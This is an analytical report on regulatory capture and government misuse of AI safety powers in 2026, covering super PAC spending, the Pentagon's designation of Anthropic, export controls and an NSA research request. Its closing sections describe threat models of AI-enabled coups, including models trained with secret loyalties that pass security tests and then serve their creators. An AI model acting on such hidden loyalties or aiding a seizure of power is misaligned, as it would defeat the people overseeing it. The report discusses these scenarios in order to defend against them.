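Frontier AI looks like a good fit for Stigler's theory, with a handful of developers on one side and nearly everyone else on the other. But Stigler also told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, which are a poor guide. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. Drug approval, for example, raises the profits of companies whose drugs pass, but it also protects patients.

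### A stricter standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a much tougher test. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated so that evidence or argument could prove it wrong
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- that the industry deliberately acted to move it, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

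By this standard, neither an outcome the industry likes nor a motive proves capture. Officials may have made a mistake, or a good rule may happen to suit the companies. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a limit on cotton dust in American textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they wanted the rule kept to deter new competitors. But the rule could also have lasted because the public supported it, or because American law is hard to change.

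A letter from 1892 that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture is also weak evidence, because it shows only that one interested person expected capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railway regulator, because the regulator would come to share the railways' point of view.

The two editors also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or with an entirely new agency. Stigler worried mainly about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. A more relevant danger for AI safety may be that companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, which the editors call corrosive capture.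 One of their examples is the federal bank regulators who stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that this test is so demanding that perhaps no case could pass it without controversy. The editors partly concede this in a footnote. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry to the American market until Congress abolished it, but even there they find the evidence of industry action incomplete.

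The objection is a good reason to worry about capture without waiting for full proof, since a lack of proof does not show that an agency is healthy. But the test still helps an assessor find out which evidence is missing and where to look for it.

### What experts said about AI in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of capture in AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two had worked for Congress, four were European, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited them to add to it, and asked which mattered most in AI.

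| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others, or promote their own practices as the standard | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power influence what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones | 9 |
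| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies fund campaigns or offer favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

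The experts also mentioned the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry, but disagreed about how much it mattered yet.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Together they named 14 goals for AI regulation, but preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews. It would therefore be hard to agree on a standard for the public interest, which is the first part of proving capture.

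These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small, and the list probably shaped the answers. The interviews also predate most of the events in this report. Only four experts named donations as important, for instance, though one cited a 2023 announcement by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund candidates who opposed regulation it considered misguided.

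Newer work is broader but no closer to measuring capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common included companies disregarding existing laws (17%) and interpreting them in contentious ways (14%). The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

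The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The study is not presented as a measure of how much capture occurs. Its definition is also looser than the one in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, because it covers companies that break privacy laws, which does not necessarily involve influencing the regulator.

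### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI money went into the 2026 midterms mainly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
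| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals may be higher because they cover more than congressional races. For example, Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it is spent on elections.

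There is plenty of evidence here that industry acted deliberately. Leading the Future announced its aims, reported its spending, and tried hard to defeat one legislator, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, in which Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

There is much less evidence that policy moved. The winner of that primary, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because most of its general election money went to safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. The candidate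 it backed for governor of Florida won, then publicly supported the state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elections is less likely to count as capture, because voters have approved it. But Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The defence is weaker in this case, because voters who chose a candidate because of immigration have not approved light regulation of AI.

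The money may do more to stop new laws than to change existing ones. Opponents need only 41 senators to sustain a filibuster, and Bores's defeat might frighten other legislators. To prove capture by obstruction, an assessor would have to show that a particular bill served the public, that it would otherwise have passed, and that donors' money or threats changed enough votes. Nobody has shown this yet for the three frontier AI bills before Congress. For now, legislators may fear voters more than donors, since two-thirds of those in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

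### Officials with financial ties to the industry

Many officials in the Trump administration stand to gain if AI companies prosper. According to ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, 380 of the president's political appointees or their spouses have financial ties to the chip maker Nvidia, more than 320 to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and more than 240 to Meta. Trump has not put his own assets in a blind trust and still buys and sells shares, according to a Washington Post report that Goddard quotes in *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (2026).

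The most detailed case concerns the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, who leads the administration's effort to build AI infrastructure and wants data centres on public land. In an analysis for ProPublica, a campaign group valued his holdings in AI companies at between $18.1 million and $64.4 million. Before taking office he agreed to resign from the investment firm he had co-founded, but kept his financial interest in it. Ethics lawyers thought his holdings probably complied with the criminal law on conflicts of interest. Some said he should still avoid decisions that benefit an industry in which he has invested so much. His department denies that his investments influence his decisions.

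All this shows motive, but the large counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world, so many people with no influence over AI policy own its shares. An official who favours AI companies to raise the value of his own portfolio may be self-dealing, but this is capture only if the industry acted to bring it about.

A decision in May 2026 comes closer to meeting the full standard. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, Trump called off his order on model testing, which White House staff had spent months negotiating, after a last-minute call from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had no warning and were unhappy about it. The version Trump signed in June cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. Revolving Door Project, a campaign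 group, accuses Sacks of steering policy to the industry's benefit and notes his extensive investments in AI in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

So policy moved in the direction that many developers preferred, and someone with a stake in the industry helped to move it. But the evidence for capture is incomplete. Sacks may have acted on his own beliefs rather than on the industry's behalf, though technology executives reportedly also called Trump. A 90-day review may not have served the public better, since a longer review also delays access for the people who defend computer networks. And this was a single decision, while capture means a repeated pattern. The case would be much stronger if the administration's next few decisions on testing went the same way after similar calls.

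### Rules that developers write themselves

The six signatories of the White House's Joint Commitment helped write the duties they accepted. YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026) alleges that three of them are also building the body that would certify their auditors. The article is an opinion piece and therefore weak evidence, but the claim is worth checking because, if it is true, the developers would influence who audits them as well as what the auditors look for.

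Industry action is obvious in a case like this, but it may be harmless. Companies know things about their models that officials do not, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. To show that policy moved away from the public interest, an assessor must compare the final rule with an earlier or alternative version. The Joint Commitment did not replace an earlier duty, so its weakness alone would not show a shift.

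California is a better comparison. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, lets developers decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. The law became weaker after the companies had worked to weaken it, which meets two parts of the standard. But the governor gave his own reasons for the veto, and academic experts he had convened influenced the new bill. It is also disputed whether the public lost by the change, since SB 1047 might have tied developers to safeguards that soon went out of date.

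Comparing successive drafts can also help test for capture. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through several drafts, and industry took part in writing them. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that each version was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. That is good evidence of a shift, but to connect it to the companies, an assessor would need to match each deletion to developers' comments and rule out pressure from governments that wanted weaker rules for their own reasons.

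### Regulation as a weapon against rivals

The opposite worry is that large developers want strict regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. This is closer to what Stigler had in mind, and it came up in a 2026 dispute over antitrust law. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

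Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied a few days later without naming Anthropic. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion, but the administration later responded similarly when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. By 7 October, it had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

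Ferguson had reason to be suspicious. An agreed slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage, and companies allowed to discuss safety in private could also discuss prices. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also undercut the request by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already worked together on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows companies to cooperate on preventing a catastrophe.

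But Ferguson's argument rests on motive, so it fails to meet the same standard as the accusations against officials who own Nvidia shares. The companies have not received their exemption, so policy has not moved. Anthropic would also bear some of the cost of a slowdown, and agreeing to slow down is much more likely to need legal protection than talking about safety. Some critics also have an interest in the outcome. Aidan Gomez, who called the proposal an attempt by incumbents to shape regulation, runs Cohere, a smaller competitor. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits them.

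In that study, only three of the 17 experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because a single training run could cost billions of dollars, which few newcomers could afford anyway. Another suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would have to pay for them too.

The details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than the identity of the company behind it. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is poorly suited to keeping out start-ups. A waiver would be less worrying if it covered named safety topics for a fixed period, let smaller developers take part and required a government observer to be present. If the large developers rejected those terms, Ferguson's suspicion would seem much better founded.

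### Depending on developers for knowledge

An agency can be captured without a donation, a shareholding or a lobbyist if it drifts towards an industry's view because the industry knows more than it does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this process need not be corrupt, since regulators find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it starts when policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn to experts who work for dominant companies with something to gain.

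Of the two main government testers, CAISI has about $10 million a year and a small staff, while UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year, roughly eight or nine times as much, and more than 100 technical staff. Both have far less money than the companies they examine. Alphabet plans to spend at least $195 billion this year on data centres and AI technology, or about CAISI's annual budget every half hour. The two political networks spent more than twice CAISI's annual budget on the Bores primary.

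Examining a model costs far less than training one, so a tester does not need to match a developer's budget. It does need enough people and computing power to check the developer's claims. CAISI has to do this for every major American developer, across cyber, biological and chemical risks. Even the better-funded British institute had trouble keeping up this year, when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its simulated company network within hours.

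An agency could be captured without bribery. Suppose it must decide how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task before the agency calls the result reassuring. The developer's engineers honestly report that they use 20. The agency lacks the resources to find out whether the model would succeed after 200, so it also adopts 20, and the developer doesn't have to change anything. After a few dozen decisions like this, the official test closely resembles the developer's own and misses the same problems.

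Two other pressures would push in the same direction. The first is that developers give access voluntarily, so a tester who demands too much may lose it. Britain's loss of access to Anthropic's new models in September shows how quickly that can happen, although nobody has established the reason. The second is testers' career interests. One expert in the 2024 interviews compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible specialists had ties to the industry or wanted to work for it. An agency that refuses to hire people from developers loses much of the available expertise, but hiring them invites the suspicion that led to Collin Burns losing his job at CAISI.

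Carpenter and Moss accept that regulators can come to think like the companies they regulate without noticing, but they call this capture only if the companies deliberately caused it. Nobody did so in the hacking example. The lack of intent would not make the public any safer, so an assessor should record an agency's dependence on developers even without signs of intent.

There are sometimes signs that companies act deliberately. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies withheld information about their training data, and that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. If an assessor could document that a company withheld facts a regulator needs and then offered to explain the subject, that would count as deliberate action.

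However, cutting off contact with developers would be a mistake. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a mathematical model in which an industry can both inform a regulator and pull the regulator's preferences towards its own. The industry is willing to supply the information partly because it may gain influence by doing so. A regulator immune to influence may therefore learn less and write worse rules, so complete immunity is generally not the best choice.

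It is probably better to give the agency sources of advice outside the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding it independently of the companies. Licensed private verifiers might add to that expertise, and cooling-off rules could make officials less likely to favour companies that might later hire them. More money for CAISI would also help if the centre spent it on repeating developers' tests with its own staff and computers.

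An assessor can check an agency's published work for signs that it depends on developers. Evidence of independence includes rejecting a developer's method, finding a danger the developer missed, or reporting a result the developer wanted to keep quiet. A report that a model is powerful is weaker evidence, since the developer may welcome the publicity. UK AISI still publishes enough to allow some of these checks. CAISI no longer does, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are independent of the companies that help run them. There is no public evidence that developers asked for this secrecy.

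## Checking how a government could misuse safety powers

A captured agency regulates companies too lightly, but a government can also misuse its safety powers. After a change of rulers, the agency may still have its staff, budget and legal authority, so the regime would pass the earlier tests even if the new rulers used the agency to punish critics, help friendly companies or keep the best models for themselves.

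To check for this, an assessor reads each power as an opponent in office would. A supporter of strict AI rules should picture them in the hands of the politician they trust least, and then ask:

- What must an official find before using the power, and who checks the finding?
- Can the official use it against one company and spare its rivals?
- Does the company see the reasons, and get a chance to answer, before the order takes effect?
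- When does the order lapse if nobody renews it?
- What could the official demand in return for lifting it?

The last question matters even where courts are strong. A developer may concede to the government in the first week rather than wait six months for a judge to strike down an order.

### Peterson's model of political turnover

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, good procedures can help a bad successor. A language model's output is uncertain, so an agency has to add thresholds, standard reasons and records that will stand up to legal challenge. These sort each proposed action into "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the line between the two the "alignment surface", which does not refer to alignment in the AI safety sense.

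The model has three stages:

1. Legislators and agencies set up safeguards that are slow to change, such as limits on access and quick ways to appeal.
2. Under pressure to modernise, agencies decide what share of their decisions to route through AI-assisted review (x) and how far to standardise that review (s).
3. A successor inherits the system. With probability δ the successor is an autocrat, and otherwise a democrat.

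An autocrat can break the rules openly and hope that enforcement fails. In the model, F₀ is the chance that this succeeds. The autocrat can also work within the rules where the law is unclear. Officials draft an action that would weaken the checks on the executive, see whether the review flags it, revise it and try again. In an older bureaucracy, they would have to persuade many human officials, any of whom might refuse or leak. An AI-assisted process follows instructions more readily, and officials can apply what they learn from one case to the next.

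An autocrat is more likely to succeed in misusing safety powers if officials can make many attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 produces something harmful that passes review and stays in force long enough to matter. If officials can make 50 attempts in each of 20 offices, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a rule limits them to five attempts per office, the chance falls to about 10%.

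Peterson simplifies this search into a single measure of exposure:

μ = μ₀ + ηxs

Here μ₀ is the exposure without any standardised system, and η reflects how easily insiders can exploit one. Safeguards lower both. The chance that an autocrat succeeds within the rules is 1 − e^(−μ). Keeping that chance below p requires μ = μ₀ + ηxs to stay below −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.105 if p is 10%. Peterson counts the inherited procedures as exploitable above that threshold. Because x and s are multiplied, a standard procedure may be safe in one small office but dangerous when used across a whole government.

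The threshold does not depend on δ, the probability of an autocratic successor, because it measures the risk once an autocrat is in office. That probability matters at the second stage, when agencies weigh the gains from AI against the expected loss. A government that thinks an autocrat is unlikely will build a larger and more standardised system, which leaves more for an autocrat to exploit if one takes office.

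The chance that an autocrat succeeds by either route is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

More standardised auditing lowers F₀ because overseers can spot open violations more easily, but each further step helps less than the one before, while μ keeps rising. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, where each step halves the chance of successful open abuse and μ is 0.05 + 0.4s.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse inside the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
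| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 36% | 38% |

The risk is lowest at about s = 0.42. Beyond that point, further standardisation helps insiders learn the system more than it deters open abuse.

When Peterson separates the two effects, records that help outside overseers always lower the risk, and only stable, reusable criteria that insiders can learn raise it. This is therefore not an argument against auditing, though reforms usually bring both the records and the criteria. The recommended safeguards are limits on how many versions politicians can submit, separation between the people who evaluate an action and those who carry it out, and courts or appeal bodies that can quickly reverse a harmful decision. Agencies should have these safeguards in place before they expand, because a later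 democratic government will probably undo only part of a large system that it relies on every day.

The model is not supported by data, and its main result depends on an assumption about legal grey areas. Peterson acknowledges that the risk may never start to rise if standardisation resolves these grey areas fast enough.

Applying the model to AI safety regulation is an inference. A benefits agency decides thousands of similar cases, while an AI model tester deals with a handful of developers and has far fewer chances to probe the rules. The idea that officials can learn which justification a reviewer will accept, and then reuse it, still seems to apply.

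### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

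Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, gave a serious reason for the government's position. He said that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In court, the government added that Anthropic might keep a back door into its software, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" made it untrustworthy.

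Anthropic called the designation retaliation for its views on AI safety. It had no chance to respond beforehand. It also pointed out that the department contradicted itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology.

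Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that Anthropic had no back door into models deployed in national security systems, and that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. Anthropic won four of its five claims. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

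The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation during an active war, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic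 as supply chain risk*.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to exclude Anthropic from defence work, but does not bar the company from working with the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

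For an assessor, the majority's reading of the law is more worrying than Hegseth's motives. Nearly every frontier model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. If a refusal can make a supplier a security risk regardless of the reason, a future defence secretary could threaten any developer whose safeguards get in the way. The department would still need evidence that its fear was reasonable, and the statute covers only procurement. But developers that want defence contracts now have a reason to drop restrictions before anyone objects to them.

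The Pentagon has a legitimate interest here, because a commander can't rely on software that may refuse an order in battle. But the department could have dealt with that by buying from another supplier, as Lin noted it was free to do.

The case loosely resembles the search in Peterson's model. Officials took the same action in two legal forms. One failed in California, but the other still succeeded in Washington. The government "only had to win once", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Unlike in the model, officials tried both forms together instead of learning from the first. If the Washington majority is right, the use of the power was also lawful.

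### Export controls on a frontier developer

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone.

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra guardrails for public use, and officials believed someone had found a way past them. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic business partner. Reuters reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government was also concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

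Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had given evidence only verbally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the method was to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could do too. The company thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

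The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The commerce secretary reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

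These are sensible commitments, and the episode may have made the models safer. But the government obtained the commitments by taking a company's best products off the market without publishing its evidence. 18 days later, it had promises that covered even models nobody had built yet. A president could use the same method to demand that models give friendlier answers about politics.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

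Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. Cooperation is a bad test, because it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Cato also complains that the president can withdraw a model without meeting any threshold, publishing reasons or facing an appeal. This complaint fits export controls much better than it fits federal powers over AI in general. Anthropic won in court in California, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review, and few lawsuits would be over in 18 days anyway.

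### The request to pause cryptography research

The latest case involves no formal order. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, and to limit any later work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither side had confirmed or denied the report by the next day.

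VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

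In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not mention a pause. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also said they now planned to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

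The NSA's request looks reasonable given what is known. A stolen method for breaking encryption could do enormous damage, and the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, then released guidelines for businesses.

However, the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Under less scrupulous leaders, a small research team that answers to the agency could privately supply it with ways to read other people's messages. The request needed no legal basis, and a developer that had watched the events of June would find it hard to refuse.

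VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders don't know which models the administration held back or why, so they can't tell whether it chose the most dangerous ones or those of the companies it favours least.

### Reading the powers as an opponent would

The table applies the test to the main powers that the US government used or threatened to use in 2026.

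| Power | Use for safety | Use by an opponent in office | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain designation | Keeping sabotaged software out of defence systems | Punishing a developer that refuses certain uses | The courts, which have disagreed so far |
| Export controls | Keeping dangerous models away from foreign attackers | Withdrawing a critic's model until it makes concessions | Congress, and the courts to a small extent |
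| Secret vetting before release | Finding dangers early | Delaying the rivals of a friendly company | Officials inside the government |
| Requests to pause research | Stopping dangerous findings from spreading | Reserving a capability for the government | The developer's willingness to refuse |
| Consumer protection law | Making developers keep their public promises | Penalising models for supposed political bias | The courts |

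The last row is plausible. Cato reports that the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and intends to treat ideological bias as a possible deceptive practice. A Republican who welcomes that might object if a Democratic commission used the same theory against a model it accused of spreading misinformation.

Most of these powers have hardly any standardisation, in Peterson's terms, so further rules would lower the risk of abuse. They seem a long way from the point where insiders learn to pass a standard review. Congress could require a written finding that a model poses a specified danger, apply the same threshold to every developer, and give the company a few days to answer. The law would need an exception for emergencies, because some models may be too dangerous to leave running during a hearing. Requiring reasons and a chance to reply would have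 mattered more in June than an automatic expiry after 30 days, a common protection against abuse of emergency powers, which would have made no difference.

### How a small group could use AI to seize a state

The misuse described so far has been pressure on companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much worse outcome, in which a few people, or even one, use advanced AI to take over a country. People planning a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and some refuse. If AI systems did the same jobs, plotters would no longer need those people's consent. The paper says this could happen even in an established democracy, and describes three ways in which advanced AI makes it easier.

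- *Open loyalty.* A head of state or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- *Secret loyalty.* The leaders of an AI project train a model to serve them covertly. It passes the security tests, the armed forces put it into their systems, and it later acts on the leaders' behalf.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a company or government have far better AI than anyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking, and use it to build up power until they can stage a coup.

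The paper recommends that developers write and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The argument relies on forecasts that AI will be able to replace most of the people who might refuse, including those with weapons, and that a group will gain this AI before its rivals catch up. Competition between several developers currently gives some protection against one group having exclusive access. It gives less protection against AI that is openly loyal to a leader, because a president could buy obedient systems from any willing supplier.

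The events of 2026 suggest that some of the safeguards are harder to apply than they first seem. Buying from several suppliers protects the public only if some of them might refuse an improper order. Excluding a supplier for refusing removes part of that protection, though a company that refuses lawful uses goes further than the proposal requires. A model that follows all lawful orders and no unlawful ones would satisfy much of what the Pentagon wants and the proposal recommends, but someone would still have to decide which orders are lawful, possibly during a constitutional crisis.

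Confining the cryptography findings to a few people who work with one agency creates the kind of exclusive access that the authors fear, but sharing a way to break encryption with many groups would be reckless. It is probably better to keep the method secret but tell a few bodies outside the agency, such as the congressional intelligence committees, that it exists and how the agency uses it.

### Whether weaker governments would be safer

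Giving governments as little power over AI as possible, to prevent such misuse, would leave companies holding the dangerous systems with nobody to check them. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a related argument in support of the Pentagon: decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and a vendor able to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

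This is a strong reply, and the work on AI-enabled coups supports much of it. A model's secret loyalty would most likely originate inside a developer, and the people who planted it would be unlikely to report themselves. Internal checks are also unreliable. OpenAI's board had clear authority over its chief executive in 2023, yet he returned days after it fired him. If the government could not demand access to a model, the armed forces might have to take the developer's word that the model was safe to deploy.

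But the reply supports some government powers much better than others. Inspecting a model for hidden loyalties gives officials little direct control over its developer. Blocking a release gives them more, because they can use it to punish a company. Deciding what a model does and who may use it is the most dangerous power, because a group planning a coup would want it. A regime could therefore allow wide inspection, let officials block a model only for stated reasons that a court can review, and forbid any office from taking exclusive control of a frontier model.

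Even inspection carries some risk, because testers use versions of the models without safeguards, which would also be useful to plotters. Logging every use and having more than one institution hold the logs would make it harder for officials to secretly use these versions.

Companies and governments can restrain each other only while different people run them. In early 2025 Elon Musk owned xAI while leading the Department of Government Efficiency. He showed no sign of planning a coup. But if one person ran a developer and also influenced which officials kept their jobs, an inspector who found a secret loyalty in that developer's model might be afraid to report it. An assessor should check whether anyone appears under both a company and a government on the dependency list, and if so, should not count the two as checks on each other.

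## Testing who keeps control in a coup or state collapse

In a coup or state collapse, two or more groups may claim to be the government, and the people guarding a dangerous asset have to decide whom to obey. An assessor therefore needs to know who would keep custody of model weights and data centres until the dispute is settled.

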